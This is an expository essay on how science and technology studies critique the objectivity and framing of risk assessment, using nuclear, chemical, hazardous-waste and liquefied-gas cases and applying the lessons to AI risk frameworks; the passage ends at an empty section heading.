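# Critiques of Risk Assessment from Science and Technology Studies, and Their Application to AI

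## Risk assessment and the field that studies it

Risk assessment means estimating what harm an activity could cause and how likely that harm is. Engineers assess reactors and chemical plants, toxicologists assess pesticides, and AI companies now assess their models. Governments and firms use the results to decide whether an activity may go ahead and with what safeguards. Deciding what to do about an assessed risk is called risk management, though international standards use that term for the whole process, including assessment.

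Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people produce, come to trust and use scientific knowledge and technology. Since the 1970s, STS scholars have criticised risk assessors for claiming more objectivity than their methods can give. They also argue that assessors make undeclared value judgements in their calculations, such as which harms to count, and assign probabilities where nobody knows enough to support a number. In *Risk Assessment of Technological Systems*, Brian Wynne (1984) argued that a risk problem has no objective definition. He said the aim was to show how fragile the authority of formal assessments becomes once the public turns sceptical, not to stop such assessments.

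### Defining risk

The conventional definition is a multiplication. Risk, R, equals the probability P of a harmful event times its consequence C:

R = P × C

The result is an expected value. TU Delft's engineering textbook page *Definition of Risk* explains that if P is a probability per year and C is a sum in euros, R is in euros per year. A storage tank with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a fire costing €10 million has a risk of €10,000 a year, which a manager can compare with the price of a sprinkler.

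Multiplying probability by consequence is convenient, but it can hide differences between risks. An accident that kills 10,000 people with a probability of one in a million per year and an accident that kills one person with a probability of one in a hundred per year both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, though few people would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), two consultants who worked on nuclear safety, rejected the multiplication as misleading for this reason in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence, and they defined a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what follows if it does.

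Each possible accident then fills one row of a table, with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk is the whole table, or "set of triplets":

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The analyst can sort the rows by severity and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst, to get a curve showing the chance of at least a given level of damage. Averaging the curve gives the expected value again, but Kaplan and Garrick thought this lost a great deal of information. They also wanted analysts to admit doubt about the curve itself, so the fuller version of the definition replaces each single probability with a distribution of possible frequencies. This produces a family of curves, from which the analyst can report, for example, 90% confidence that accidents of a given size happen no more often than a stated rate.

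This version depends on a distinction between frequency and probability. Frequency is how often something happens in repeated trials, real or imagined. Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a degree of confidence, so it varies with what a person knows. Absolute risk, they wrote, "always ends up being somebody else's perceived risk." Their example is a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox had a rattlesnake in it. The man would have seen no risk in reaching in for his mail, while anybody who knew about the snake would have seen a large one.

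That sounds close to what STS scholars were arguing at the time, but the two engineers concluded that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical curves, and that risk is objective in this sense. Wynne disputes this step. In Wynne's account, equally competent analysts often reach very different results because they have made different and equally defensible assumptions about what the system is and where it ends. More evidence of the same kind does not settle such a difference.

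Kaplan and Garrick also answered critics who said that no list of accidents is ever complete. They added one more row, N + 1, to cover all the scenarios nobody has thought of. The analyst estimates its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence here is that no such accident has happened yet. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out, fairly, that the alternatives to a reactor have unlisted accidents too. But the extra row works better for technologies with a long record. Decades of operation without surprises can lower its probability, whereas two years of experience provide very little evidence, so the result depends mostly on what the analyst believed at the start.

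### The steps of an assessment

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into five stages, following ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. A waterworks that stores chlorine can illustrate these stages.

1. **Planning.** The assessors fix the scope and the criteria. They decide whether tanker deliveries belong to the system, whose injuries count, and what level of risk is too high. The last of these is the risk acceptance criterion, for instance that no neighbour may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of death per year.
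2. **Identification.** They list what could go wrong, such as a corroded valve, a driver who overfills the tank, or a flood.
3. **Analysis.** They estimate how likely each event is and how bad it would be.
4. **Evaluation.** They compare the estimates with the criterion.
5. **Mitigation.** If the risk is too high, the operator installs an alarm or a smaller tank, and the assessors repeat the analysis.

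ISO 31000 uses "risk assessment" to mean only identification, analysis and evaluation. Many STS criticisms concern the planning stage, where most choices precede any measurement.

Standards differ on what counts as risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses, so a company may list a missed launch date and an explosion in the same risk register. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues give Guide 51 priority for advanced AI because they consider protecting people the main purpose there.

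Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation. People accept risks in return for benefits, and they have reason to refuse even a small risk if they could get the same benefit more safely or remove the danger cheaply. On this view, a fixed numerical limit on acceptable risk already contains a judgement about benefits and alternatives. The usual way to keep such judgements out of the science has been to separate risk assessment from risk management, a doctrine the US National Research Council set out in its 1983 "Red Book".

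### Fault trees and event trees

Serious accidents in complex plants are too rare for analysts to estimate their probability by counting them, so analysts calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment, and its two main tools are event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forward, branching into success and failure at each safety system. In the reactor case described in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Event tree*, every path ends in safe recovery or a damaged core. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to its causes. NRC's *Fault tree* links these causes with logical connectors such as AND and OR. The fault tree supplies the failure probability that the analyst needs at a branch of the event tree.

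Suppose a pipe carrying cooling water to a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. An emergency system then has to take over. It has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one power supply. Each pump fails to start one time in 100, and the power fails one time in 1,000. Emergency cooling is lost if both pumps fail OR the power fails. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the two pump failures (an AND) and gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The analyst then adds the probability of a power failure (the OR), which is accurate enough when the numbers are small, and gets 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011. If the emergency system fails, operators can still connect a backup supply by hand, but they fail to do so one time in ten. The event tree then has three paths.

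| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | 0.001 × 0.9989 | 0.000999 | Safe |
| Emergency cooling fails, backup works | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.9 | 0.00000099 | Safe |
| Both fail | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1 | 0.00000011 | Core damage |

Core damage by this route has a frequency of about one in nine million per year. A full assessment repeats this calculation for every initiating event and adds up the frequencies of all the paths that lead to the same outcome.

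Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose they share a maintenance crew, so that when one fails the other fails one time in ten. The probability that both fail is then 0.001, the probability that the emergency system fails is 0.002, and the frequency of core damage nearly doubles. Suppose also that operators in a dark and noisy control room fail half the time. The frequency rises to one in a million, nine times the first estimate, even though the pumps and pipes have not changed. Wynne observes that such linked failures matter most where people play a large part in the system, and that the input figures vary greatly in quality. Some come from good statistics, some are extrapolated from the record of ordinary steam boilers to nuclear pressure vessels, and some are guesses.

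Regulators acknowledge much of this. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the results as a spectrum of outcomes that no single number can represent. It says that estimates of how often a core might be damaged have relatively small uncertainties, while estimates of the resulting illness and economic loss have the largest, because they depend on factors such as the wind. The NRC's remedies are better models and data, or safety margins wide enough to cover the uncertainty.

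Institutions have also judged risk estimates by whether they liked the results. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. This discouraged NASA from doing further quantitative analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

### How STS came to risk

*What is STS?*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, traces the roots of science and technology studies to the period between the world wars. It gives a central place to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which encouraged scholars to study scientific facts as the products of socially conditioned investigation. One stream of research then examined how science works and what makes its facts credible. Another examined the effects and control of technology, including how societies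 should measure risks and set safety standards. Risk assessment belongs to both streams because it consists of scientific claims that people produce to control a technology.

Disputes over nuclear power brought risk assessment and science and technology studies (STS) together. Sheila Jasanoff described STS as having developed in close parallel with nuclear energy at a National Academies workshop on nuclear power, recorded in *Lessons from the Field of Science and Technology Studies* (2022). One formative case was the Windscale inquiry of 1977, a public hearing in Britain on a proposed plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. The chairman and the industry treated the question as being about a single plant. Objectors thought the plutonium it produced would lead to many more nuclear projects, and wanted those risks considered too. Wynne studied the inquiry in *Rationality and Ritual*, first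 published in 1982, and criticised the rationalist assumptions behind such hearings.

The other disputes were about chemicals. In the late 1970s a British government committee declared the weedkiller 2,4,5-T safe and dismissed a dossier of reported injuries from a farm workers' union as unscientific. Under further pressure, the committee added that its finding assumed proper manufacture, distribution and use. Farm workers had reason to doubt that these conditions were met, because they sprayed the chemical from drums with missing labels.

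Comparisons between countries also suggest that something besides the evidence shaped risk assessments. Jasanoff (2000) reports in *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality* that US agencies in the 1970s and 1980s gave priority to chemicals that cause cancer and put great effort into quantifying the danger, while European governments facing similar problems preferred qualitative judgements on the weight of the evidence. Jasanoff attributes some of these differences, but by no means all, to economic interests. The differences do not prove that either side assessed the chemicals badly. American law also helped to expose the assumptions behind the assessments, since companies and campaigners could sue a regulator over its technical analysis and had a strong incentive to find flaws in it.

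Five authors recur in this literature. Wynne, who took a doctorate in materials science before turning to sociology, studied how experts define the systems they assess. Jasanoff, who trained in law and teaches at Harvard, compares how governments decide what counts as evidence. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex, a former board member of Greenpeace International, works on energy and the limits of probability. He is known for a scheme that separates risk from uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, Stirling lists decisions that assessors cannot settle by calculation, such as which options to include and how to weigh benefits against harms. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz coined the term "post-normal science" for work on problems where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent" (Funtowicz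 2021).

Philosophers of science reached some of the same conclusions by reasoning from the logic of hypothesis testing. Richard Rudner in the 1950s, and Heather Douglas from 2000 onwards, argued that a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this decision depends on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong. STS scholars usually begin with a study of a particular inquiry or committee, but this argument does not depend on one.

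Psychologists of risk perception, most famously Paul Slovic, study how individuals judge dangers. They have found that people tend to rank unfamiliar risks above familiar ones, regardless of the statistics. In *The Songlines of Risk*, Jasanoff (1999) describes how the American judge Stephen Breyer used this work to argue for a powerful body of experts, well insulated from public fears. Jasanoff replied that the US Environmental Protection Agency had regained lost credibility by opening its scientific advice to scrutiny. STS scholars ask what assumptions lie behind the experts' sense of danger, as Breyer did with the public's. Some psychologists also ask this about experts, so the boundary between the two fields is loose.

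### The AI frameworks

Risk assessment has since become part of the governance of AI. The EU AI Act sets legal duties for AI systems according to categories of risk, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of broadly capable models a way to meet their obligations under the Act. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance called the AI Risk Management Framework. AI developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 specialists, finds that lawmakers ask for assessments of large-scale risk but leave the methods mostly undefined, and that the probabilistic techniques of older industries have limited use for the most advanced systems. *Adapting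 Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) is more optimistic about those techniques. In its method, assessors still trace causal chains from a model's capabilities to harm in society, but they choose among broad bands of likelihood because exact probabilities would imply false precision.

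## What it means to call a risk assessment objective

In 1975 the NRC published a study of reactor accidents, and its chairman called the result "an objective and meaningful estimate" of the risk to the public. NRC (1979) quoted those words when it withdrew part of the claim. A risk assessment can be objective in at least four senses, and it can be objective in one sense but not the others.

| Sense | What it requires | How an assessment can have it without the others |
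|---|---|---|
| True to the world | The estimate matches what happens | An engineer guesses a tank's leak rate correctly but cannot explain the guess |
| Rule-governed (mechanical objectivity) | Assessors follow fixed rules that leave no room for personal judgement | A formula written for a different kind of valve gives the wrong leak rate every time |
| Free of values | The result does not depend on what the assessors want or care about | An assessor with no stake in the plant misreads a gauge |
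| Agreed | Independent assessors reach the same result | Two rival firms train their engineers in the same way, and both overlook floods |

Kaplan and Garrick called risk objective in the sense that assessors could agree on it. Such agreement is often hard to reach. For example, three analyses of the same gas terminal gave widely different estimates of the risk of a large accident. Jasanoff (2020), in *Judgment Under Siege*, treats such disagreement as normal, because assessments of complex social and technological change typically have no single correct outcome that everyone accepts. Some estimates can still be more accurate than others, because the rate at which a tank leaks does not depend on what the assessors think.

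### Why officials turn to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to calculation when other people distrust their judgement. The usual explanation for why governments and businesses value quantification so highly is that they are copying the natural sciences. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, focuses on objectivity as the opposite of personal discretion rather than as truth. Weaker professions have to show that they followed the rules because the public does not trust them enough to accept their opinion alone. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that company figures mislead people unless an expert interprets them. They largely lost to government regulators, who wanted standard categories that would keep investors' confidence.

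Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. The congressmen who checked the figures seldom looked closely, because they wanted projects for their own districts. Power companies and railways sent people to the hearings to question the Corps's methods, because public dams and canals competed with them. The worst dispute was with another government agency, the Bureau of Reclamation. Both agencies wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, and a presidential directive gave the job to whichever agency's purpose, flood control or irrigation, brought the greater benefit. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. The dispute lasted more than a decade and helped persuade the government to impose uniform methods.

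This explains why officials adopt rules, but it does not show that the rules give wrong answers. Porter also thinks the rules have some force, even though people constantly look for ways around them. Porter suggests that tax experts with full discretion might set fairer taxes than the tax code does, but that taxpayers would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power.

### The Rasmussen study

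The 1975 reactor study began in an agency with this problem. Wellock (2021), the NRC's own historian, describes the history in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. An unpublished 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000. The agency wanted to add that such accidents were extremely unlikely, but it had no believable probability. One contractor's figures implied a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation. Another attempt gave probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion, and the AEC's staff judged the results useless.

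By 1972 the AEC had lost an important environmental case in court, and critics were accusing it of silencing a dissenting member of its own staff. The agency hired an outsider, Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probabilities with fault trees and event trees. Its general manager hoped the new study would "bury" the 1957 study, and Commissioner James Ramey had a section added that compared reactors with everyday dangers. The study was partly a response to distrust, but Saul Levine, who ran it from day to day, wanted a tool for solving engineering problems that had divided the regulators for years.

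Ramey's section became the executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). It gave a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident as one in 5 billion per year, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles and one in 2 million for lightning. Other kinds of accident and disaster were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. One chart placed the risk from 100 reactors beside the risk from meteors. These figures counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later deaths from cancer. Rasmussen's team explained in a footnote that nobody had comparable figures for the delayed effects of other accidents. The team also wrote that it had made no judgement on whether the risk was acceptable, but the comparison with meteors would have led most readers to make one.

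After complaints from Congress, the NRC, which had replaced the AEC as regulator, asked seven specialists to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the fault-tree and event-tree method sound. They could not tell whether the calculated probability of a core meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. The team had too little data, had used some wrong statistical methods, and could not quantify failures with a common cause. Lewis and colleagues also noticed that regulators' habitual caution had influenced the choice of uncertain inputs. This caution was a value judgement that affected the probabilities and raised the estimate, against the industry's interests.

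In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the study's method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, and the commission supported its wider use where the data were good enough. The electricity industry's research institute did not accept all of the criticism. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's numbers were most likely too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. Specialists who agreed on the method still disagreed about how far to trust its results.

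Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Rasmussen's team had found that the greatest danger came from small leaks, human error and other seemingly minor events, rather than the dramatic pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the NRC was neglecting this finding. According to Wellock, the accident restored the study's reputation, and the NRC now describes probabilistic risk assessment as one of its most powerful tools. Rasmussen's team had been right about which failures deserved attention, though nobody could vouch for the one-in-5-billion figure the public had heard.

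### Hazardous waste in Massachusetts

The Rasmussen study took three years and cost about four million dollars. Wynne describes an estimate that cost much less, using an account by Michael Dowling, who had taken part in one of the surveys. In 1976 Massachusetts hired a consulting firm, GCA, to find out how much hazardous waste the state produced. Waste hauliers already had to file monthly reports, but GCA found these too incomplete to use and telephoned factories instead. It got answers from 446 plants, usually the best guess of the manager or the environmental engineer.

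These plants employed 36% of the state's manufacturing workers. GCA scaled up their answers by number of employees, assuming that a firm with twice the staff produces twice the waste. The consultants admitted they had no evidence for this. They estimated a total of 37.57 million gallons of waste a year, which they thought was "probably accurate to within a factor of two".

In 1979 a second firm, Arthur D. Little, applied the same method to GCA's raw data and got a different total, 49.2 million gallons, presumably because the employment figures had changed. It added a higher estimate of 84.9 million, using figures from Connecticut, in case new water-treatment plants produced more sludge. This range became the official state statistic. Officials published it as 200,000 to 350,000 tons, assuming all the waste weighed the same as water, although sludge can be several times heavier. They then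 used the figures to argue for a state programme to control hazardous waste, with little mention of the uncertainty.

The consultants had followed a rule, and nobody accused them of wanting a particular answer. The second estimate used the same telephone calls as the first, so it did not confirm it. In 1981 the state made a better check by going back to the hauliers' reports and adding some missing waste, which gave a total of 190,000 tons. GCA's original figure, converted to tons using the density of water, comes to about 157,000, so GCA may have been fair to claim that it was within a factor of two. But neither count included illegal dumping, and the state admitted it had no idea how much there was. Wynne's case is therefore stronger against the number's official status than against its size.

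National figures varied more. An earlier estimate was 40 million tons a year. In 1983 a preliminary survey for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced an estimate of 150 million, although only a fifth of the firms surveyed said they had produced any hazardous waste. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reached 250 million by adding up the states' estimates. Better counting would have narrowed this range but could not have settled the total, which also depends on what counts as waste. Solvent contaminated with silver is waste if a factory throws it away, but it may legally be a resource if the factory stores it to recover the silver. Wynne concluded that such numbers acquire "spurious authority" simply because they exist.

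### The line between science and policy

Officials can also gain authority for a judgement by calling it science, or shield it from scientific review by calling it policy. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, describes how the EPA did both. Environmental laws of the 1970s required the agency to act before there was proof of harm, so it had to infer from animal tests which chemicals might cause cancer in people. It set out seven principles for doing so in 1972 and had seventeen by 1975. By 1985 the White House science office had a list of thirty-one, and each addition had given critics another assumption to attack.

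When the manufacturer of two pesticides asked the EPA to send its principles to the National Academy of Sciences for review, the agency stressed that they were policy. But in the legal proceedings over those pesticides, it asked the judge to accept the same principles as facts. Jasanoff argues that scientists, officials and interest groups all draw the line between science and policy in ways that favour their own claim to interpret the evidence.

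In its 1983 "Red Book", the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, told agencies to maintain "a clear conceptual distinction between assessment of risks and consideration of management alternatives". Assessors would estimate how dangerous a chemical was, and managers would then weigh the danger against costs and other options. The Council wanted this division to protect the credibility of the science. Critics suspected regulators of distorting evidence from animal studies to justify the rules they wanted, and the Council's committee warned that even the appearance of doing so would discredit both the assessment and the rules. The committee wanted agencies to keep both tasks, rather than hand assessment to a separate scientific body, and to state in writing which of their conclusions rested on science and which on policy.

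An assessor often cannot produce a number without making a policy choice. Suppose that a daily dose of 100 units of a chemical causes tumours in 10% of rats, and that people take in 0.001 units a day. If risk falls in proportion to dose, the human risk is one in a million. If the chemical is harmless below some threshold, the risk may be zero. Nobody can test millions of rats to find out which is right. The EPA's standard model was nearly proportional at low doses, which protects the public better but may restrict harmless products. The assessor has to make this kind of choice, which philosophers discuss as a problem of inductive risk, before any manager sees a result.

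Technical judgement also enters into risk management. Around 1990 the EPA asked its outside science advisers to help rank environmental problems so it could decide where to direct its efforts. Setting priorities is a manager's job, and the advisers wrote that subjective values always will, and should, influence such rankings. Jasanoff reports that people still took the result as a scientific reassessment, largely because an independent scientific body had produced it.

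The Red Book acknowledged that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine" some of the assessor's choices. Jasanoff sets this passage beside the report's calls for separation and finds the report incoherent. Her criticism seems right if the Red Book promised value-free assessments. But it doesn't undermine the demand that assessors label their policy choices, which would have helped in Massachusetts. The Council later moved away from strict separation in *Understanding Risk* (1996).

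### Objectivity as openness to criticism

A defender of risk assessment can admit that values enter an assessment and still call it objective if other people can inspect its data and assumptions, repeat the calculation and correct it. Lewis and colleagues held a similar view. They wrote that confidence in so large a study could come only from thorough peer review, and one of their main complaints was that readers could not follow a calculation through Rasmussen's report. The same standard identifies what went wrong in Massachusetts, where the second firm reused the survey instead of repeating it and officials dropped the doubts. But meeting the standard does not guarantee agreement, as disputes over the EPA's reasoning about cancer multiplied even as the agency disclosed more of it.

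In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) apply similar thinking to companies that use AI. These companies commonly ask staff to rate each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Murphy and Matthews argue that the ratings are too low because people are optimistic, stick to their first impressions and are under pressure to launch products. They present their method as a response to US policies of 2025 that call for AI systems free from ideological bias. But those policies concern what AI systems produce rather than how companies assess risks, so the argument from psychology is the better reason for the method.

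The method replaces one large question with several smaller ones that staff can answer from evidence. Instead of asking how likely a biased decision is, assessors ask whether anyone has tested the system for bias, whether the use is new, how diverse the affected people are, and whether there have been earlier incidents. There are 64 such factors. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and goes up by one for each factor that applies. If a system that might expose private data has many users and holds data that are both very sensitive and very valuable, its impact rating is 1 + 3 = 4. The ratings then go into a formula:

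Risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

Control effectiveness is a rating, also from 1 to 5, of how well the company's safeguards work. With an impact of 4, a likelihood of 3 and a control rating of 3, the score is 4.8. Raising the control rating to 4 halves the score to 2.4, and raising it to 5 brings the score to zero, no matter how likely or harmful the failure is. The 64 factors break down likelihood and impact but not control effectiveness, so the rating that affects the score most still depends largely on the assessor's opinion. A team under pressure to launch could easily lower the score by being optimistic about its safeguards.

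Rules only partly govern the method, because Murphy and Matthews let assessors give partial weight to a factor and adjust the result. The method also depends on values. Someone has to choose the factors and decide that each counts equally, and assessors are asked to consider whether a harm matters enough to the organisation, its stakeholders or its regulators to justify action. Murphy and Matthews accept this and write that eliminating subjective judgement is "neither possible nor desirable". Their strongest claim is that a written answer to each question lets an auditor see why a system got a 4 and dispute it, which is hard to do with a rating alone.

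They also expect different assessors to give more consistent ratings, but have not yet tested the method in working organisations. A first trial could give several teams the same AI system and compare their scores. Even if the teams agreed perfectly, someone would still have to check whether systems with high scores go on to cause more harm.

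## How the system is defined before anything is measured

Before assessors can estimate a risk, they have to decide what the system is, which harms count and what question they want to answer. STS scholars call these decisions framing. At the waterworks that stores chlorine, framing includes deciding whether to count the tanker deliveries and whether to assume that every driver follows the unloading instructions.

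Wynne divides uncertainty into two types. Type 1 is imprecision about a quantity in a system that everyone defines the same way. Two engineers may agree that a certain valve matters but disagree about how often it fails, because they have too few records or because the failures are partly random. Type 2 comes from a conflict over what the system is. If one engineer counts tanker crashes and the other does not, they will estimate different total risks. Testing more valves will not resolve this disagreement, because they can accept every test result and still disagree about whether to count crashes.

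In Wynne's account, analysts often mistake the second type for the first. Their training and institutional position make one definition of the system seem natural, so they do not notice choosing it. When another team gets a different number, the analysts blame poor data and ask for more measurements. Wynne expanded the scheme to four categories in 1992, but these two are enough to follow the cases below.

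### Adding up the stages of production

Wynne illustrates the problem with a formula from the risk analyst Cox, which gives the number of workers who die for each unit of a product:

R = Σ aⱼ × Qⱼ × Lⱼ × rⱼ, summed over every stage j in the set J

J is the list of production stages, such as mining, refining and running a power plant. For each stage, Q is the yearly output and a is the share of that output needed for one unit of the final product, so a times Q is the amount needed from the stage. Multiplying that amount by L, the hours of labour per unit of the stage's output, gives the hours of work, and multiplying those hours by r, the number of deaths per hour worked, gives the deaths.

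The figures in this table are invented. They compare two ways of supplying a city with electricity for a year. Technology A burns a fuel, and technology B uses solar panels.

| Stage | a × Q | L (hours per unit) | r (deaths per million hours) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: running the plant | 1 × 1 year's supply | 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B: running the plant | 1 × 1 year's supply | 1,500,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
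| A: mining the fuel | 0.2 × 10,000,000 tonnes | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B: making the panels | 0.3 × 2,000,000 panels | 2 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

If an analyst counts only the power plants, A looks safer, with 0.2 deaths to B's 0.6. Adding the mine raises A to 1.2, so B looks twice as safe. Adding the panel factory raises B to 1.32, and A looks slightly safer again. The accident rates are the same in all three counts, so even perfect accident statistics would not settle the ranking until the analysts agreed on which stages to count.

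Wynne doubts that the list has any natural end. An analyst studying coal, for example, must decide whether to count the risk of making the mine's trucks, even if the manufacturer would have made the same trucks anyway. Wynne writes that such connections are "limitless and paralyzing" once an analyst starts on them. That seems too pessimistic for many comparisons. An analyst can draw the same boundary around both technologies, and distant stages usually add little, because a mine uses only a small share of the trucks made each year. The analyst can stop once further stages are too small to change the ranking, though this doesn't help when people disagree about a large stage.

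The energy analyst Herbert Inhaber used essentially the same method in the 1970s and found high total risks for wind and solar power. According to Wynne, the totals were high because Inhaber assumed that dirty coal plants would supply the electricity when there was no wind or sun. Suppose, again with invented figures, that coal is ten times as dangerous as solar panels per unit of electricity and supplies 30% of the electricity. The combined risk is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, nearly four times that of solar panels alone, and coal causes about 80% of it.

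Wynne calls Inhaber's assumption arbitrary and says that wind and solar systems normally have storage or clean back-up. But solar power needs some source of electricity at night, and coal may have been a realistic choice on a grid that already ran on it. Inhaber's result would then describe only the danger of solar power on a coal-burning grid.

### Fifteen studies of four gas terminals

In the 1970s, energy companies wanted to build coastal terminals for liquefied gas, which takes up so little space that ships can carry it in bulk. If a tank breaks, the liquid evaporates into a cloud that can drift and catch fire. *Risk Analysis and Decision Processes* (Kunreuther, Linnerooth and colleagues, 1983) follows the decisions on four proposed terminals, in the Netherlands, Scotland, California and West Germany, and counts at least 15 studies of the risks. *Liquefied Energy Gas Terminal Risk* (Mandl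 and Lathrop, 1983) compares the most important ones, including the nine in this table.

| Terminal | Who made the assessment | Parts covered | Deaths estimated? | Conclusion on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eemshaven, Netherlands | TNO, a research institute | Ships, transfer, tanks | Yes | Low compared with other man-made risks |
| Mossmorran–Braefoot Bay, Scotland | A local action group | Ships | Yes | High compared with other man-made risks |
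| Mossmorran–Braefoot Bay | Cremer and Warner, consultants | Ships, transfer, tanks | No | Acceptable |
| Point Conception, California | Arthur D. Little, consultants | Ships, transfer, tanks | Yes | Very low |
| Point Conception | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Ships | Yes | Acceptable, similar to natural hazards |
| Point Conception | SAI, consultants | Ships, transfer, tanks | Yes | Extremely low |
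| Wilhelmshaven, West Germany | Brötz | Transfer, tanks | No | No danger under the relevant laws |
| Wilhelmshaven | Krappinger | Ships | No | None given |
| Wilhelmshaven | Federal shipping authority | Ships | Only as "few" or "many" | Not insignificant |

The assessors also differed on what could go wrong. Cremer and Warner defined risk as the probability of a destructive event, whatever its consequences, so an explosion in an empty field would count the same as one beside a town. They assumed a broken storage tank would spill 15% of its contents, while others assumed it would spill everything. Only SAI considered that one event, such as an earthquake, might break several tanks at once. TNO expected victims to die in buildings that collapsed in the blast, whereas the three Californian assessments attributed deaths to the heat. None of the nine assessments covered sabotage, and five did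 not mention uncertainty.

Only five of the assessments quantified the risk to people. Mandl and Lathrop found that the expected deaths per year varied across the sites by a factor of about 10,000, and the chance of an accident that killed ten or more people varied by a factor of about 100 million.

Wynne cites these figures as evidence of how much the analysts' choices matter, but part of the spread reflects a real difference in danger between the sites. The spread of eight orders of magnitude comes from comparing TNO's estimate for Eemshaven with SAI's for Point Conception. In 1977 about 130 people lived within 10 kilometres of Point Conception, while 9,800 lived that close to Eemshaven and roughly 100,000 to the Scottish site.

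The three assessments of Point Conception are a fairer test. SAI expected a ship to spill gas there about once in a million years, while FERC expected it about once in 120 years. Arthur D. Little's and SAI's estimates of the chance of ten or more deaths differed by up to a factor of 10,000. But the three estimates of expected deaths per year differed by only a factor of ten, because FERC made less cautious assumptions later in its calculation.

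One of those assumptions concerned how easily a drifting gas cloud would catch fire. FERC and SAI both treated each person under the cloud as a possible cause of ignition, for instance by using a car or an oven. If each person has a probability p of igniting the cloud, the chance that at least one of n people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

SAI set p, the chance that any one person would ignite the cloud, at 0.1, and FERC set it at 0.01. For 20 people, this gives an 88% chance of fire with SAI's figure and 18% with FERC's. In the empty country around Point Conception, FERC's figure means that a cloud would often disperse harmlessly. But at Wilhelmshaven, where 43,000 people lived within 10 kilometres, the same figure means that the cloud would spread over a more crowded area before it caught fire. The same assumption can therefore lower the estimated risk at one site and raise it at another.

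Mandl and Lathrop found that none of the three Californian assessments was consistently more cautious than the others. This is some evidence that analysts did not simply choose assumptions that gave the answer they wanted. Wynne also rejects deliberate bias as a full explanation and thinks that analysts' training and social position shape many of their choices without their noticing.

Much of the disagreement was nevertheless type 1. In a light wind and calm air, FERC calculated that a flammable cloud could travel 27 kilometres, while SAI calculated 2 kilometres for a somewhat larger spill. Nobody had tested a spill of more than 200 cubic metres on water, which was less than a hundredth of the size FERC and SAI were modelling. Larger experiments could have shown who was wrong about the cloud, but not whether the assessment should include sabotage.

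Mandl and Lathrop proposed combining the rival models and estimates in one analysis with wider error ranges. They thought two firms doing this would agree more closely than FERC and SAI had. They also concluded that the assessments, despite their flaws, were clearly better than less systematic ways of finding weak points in a terminal.

### Seven teams at one ammonia store

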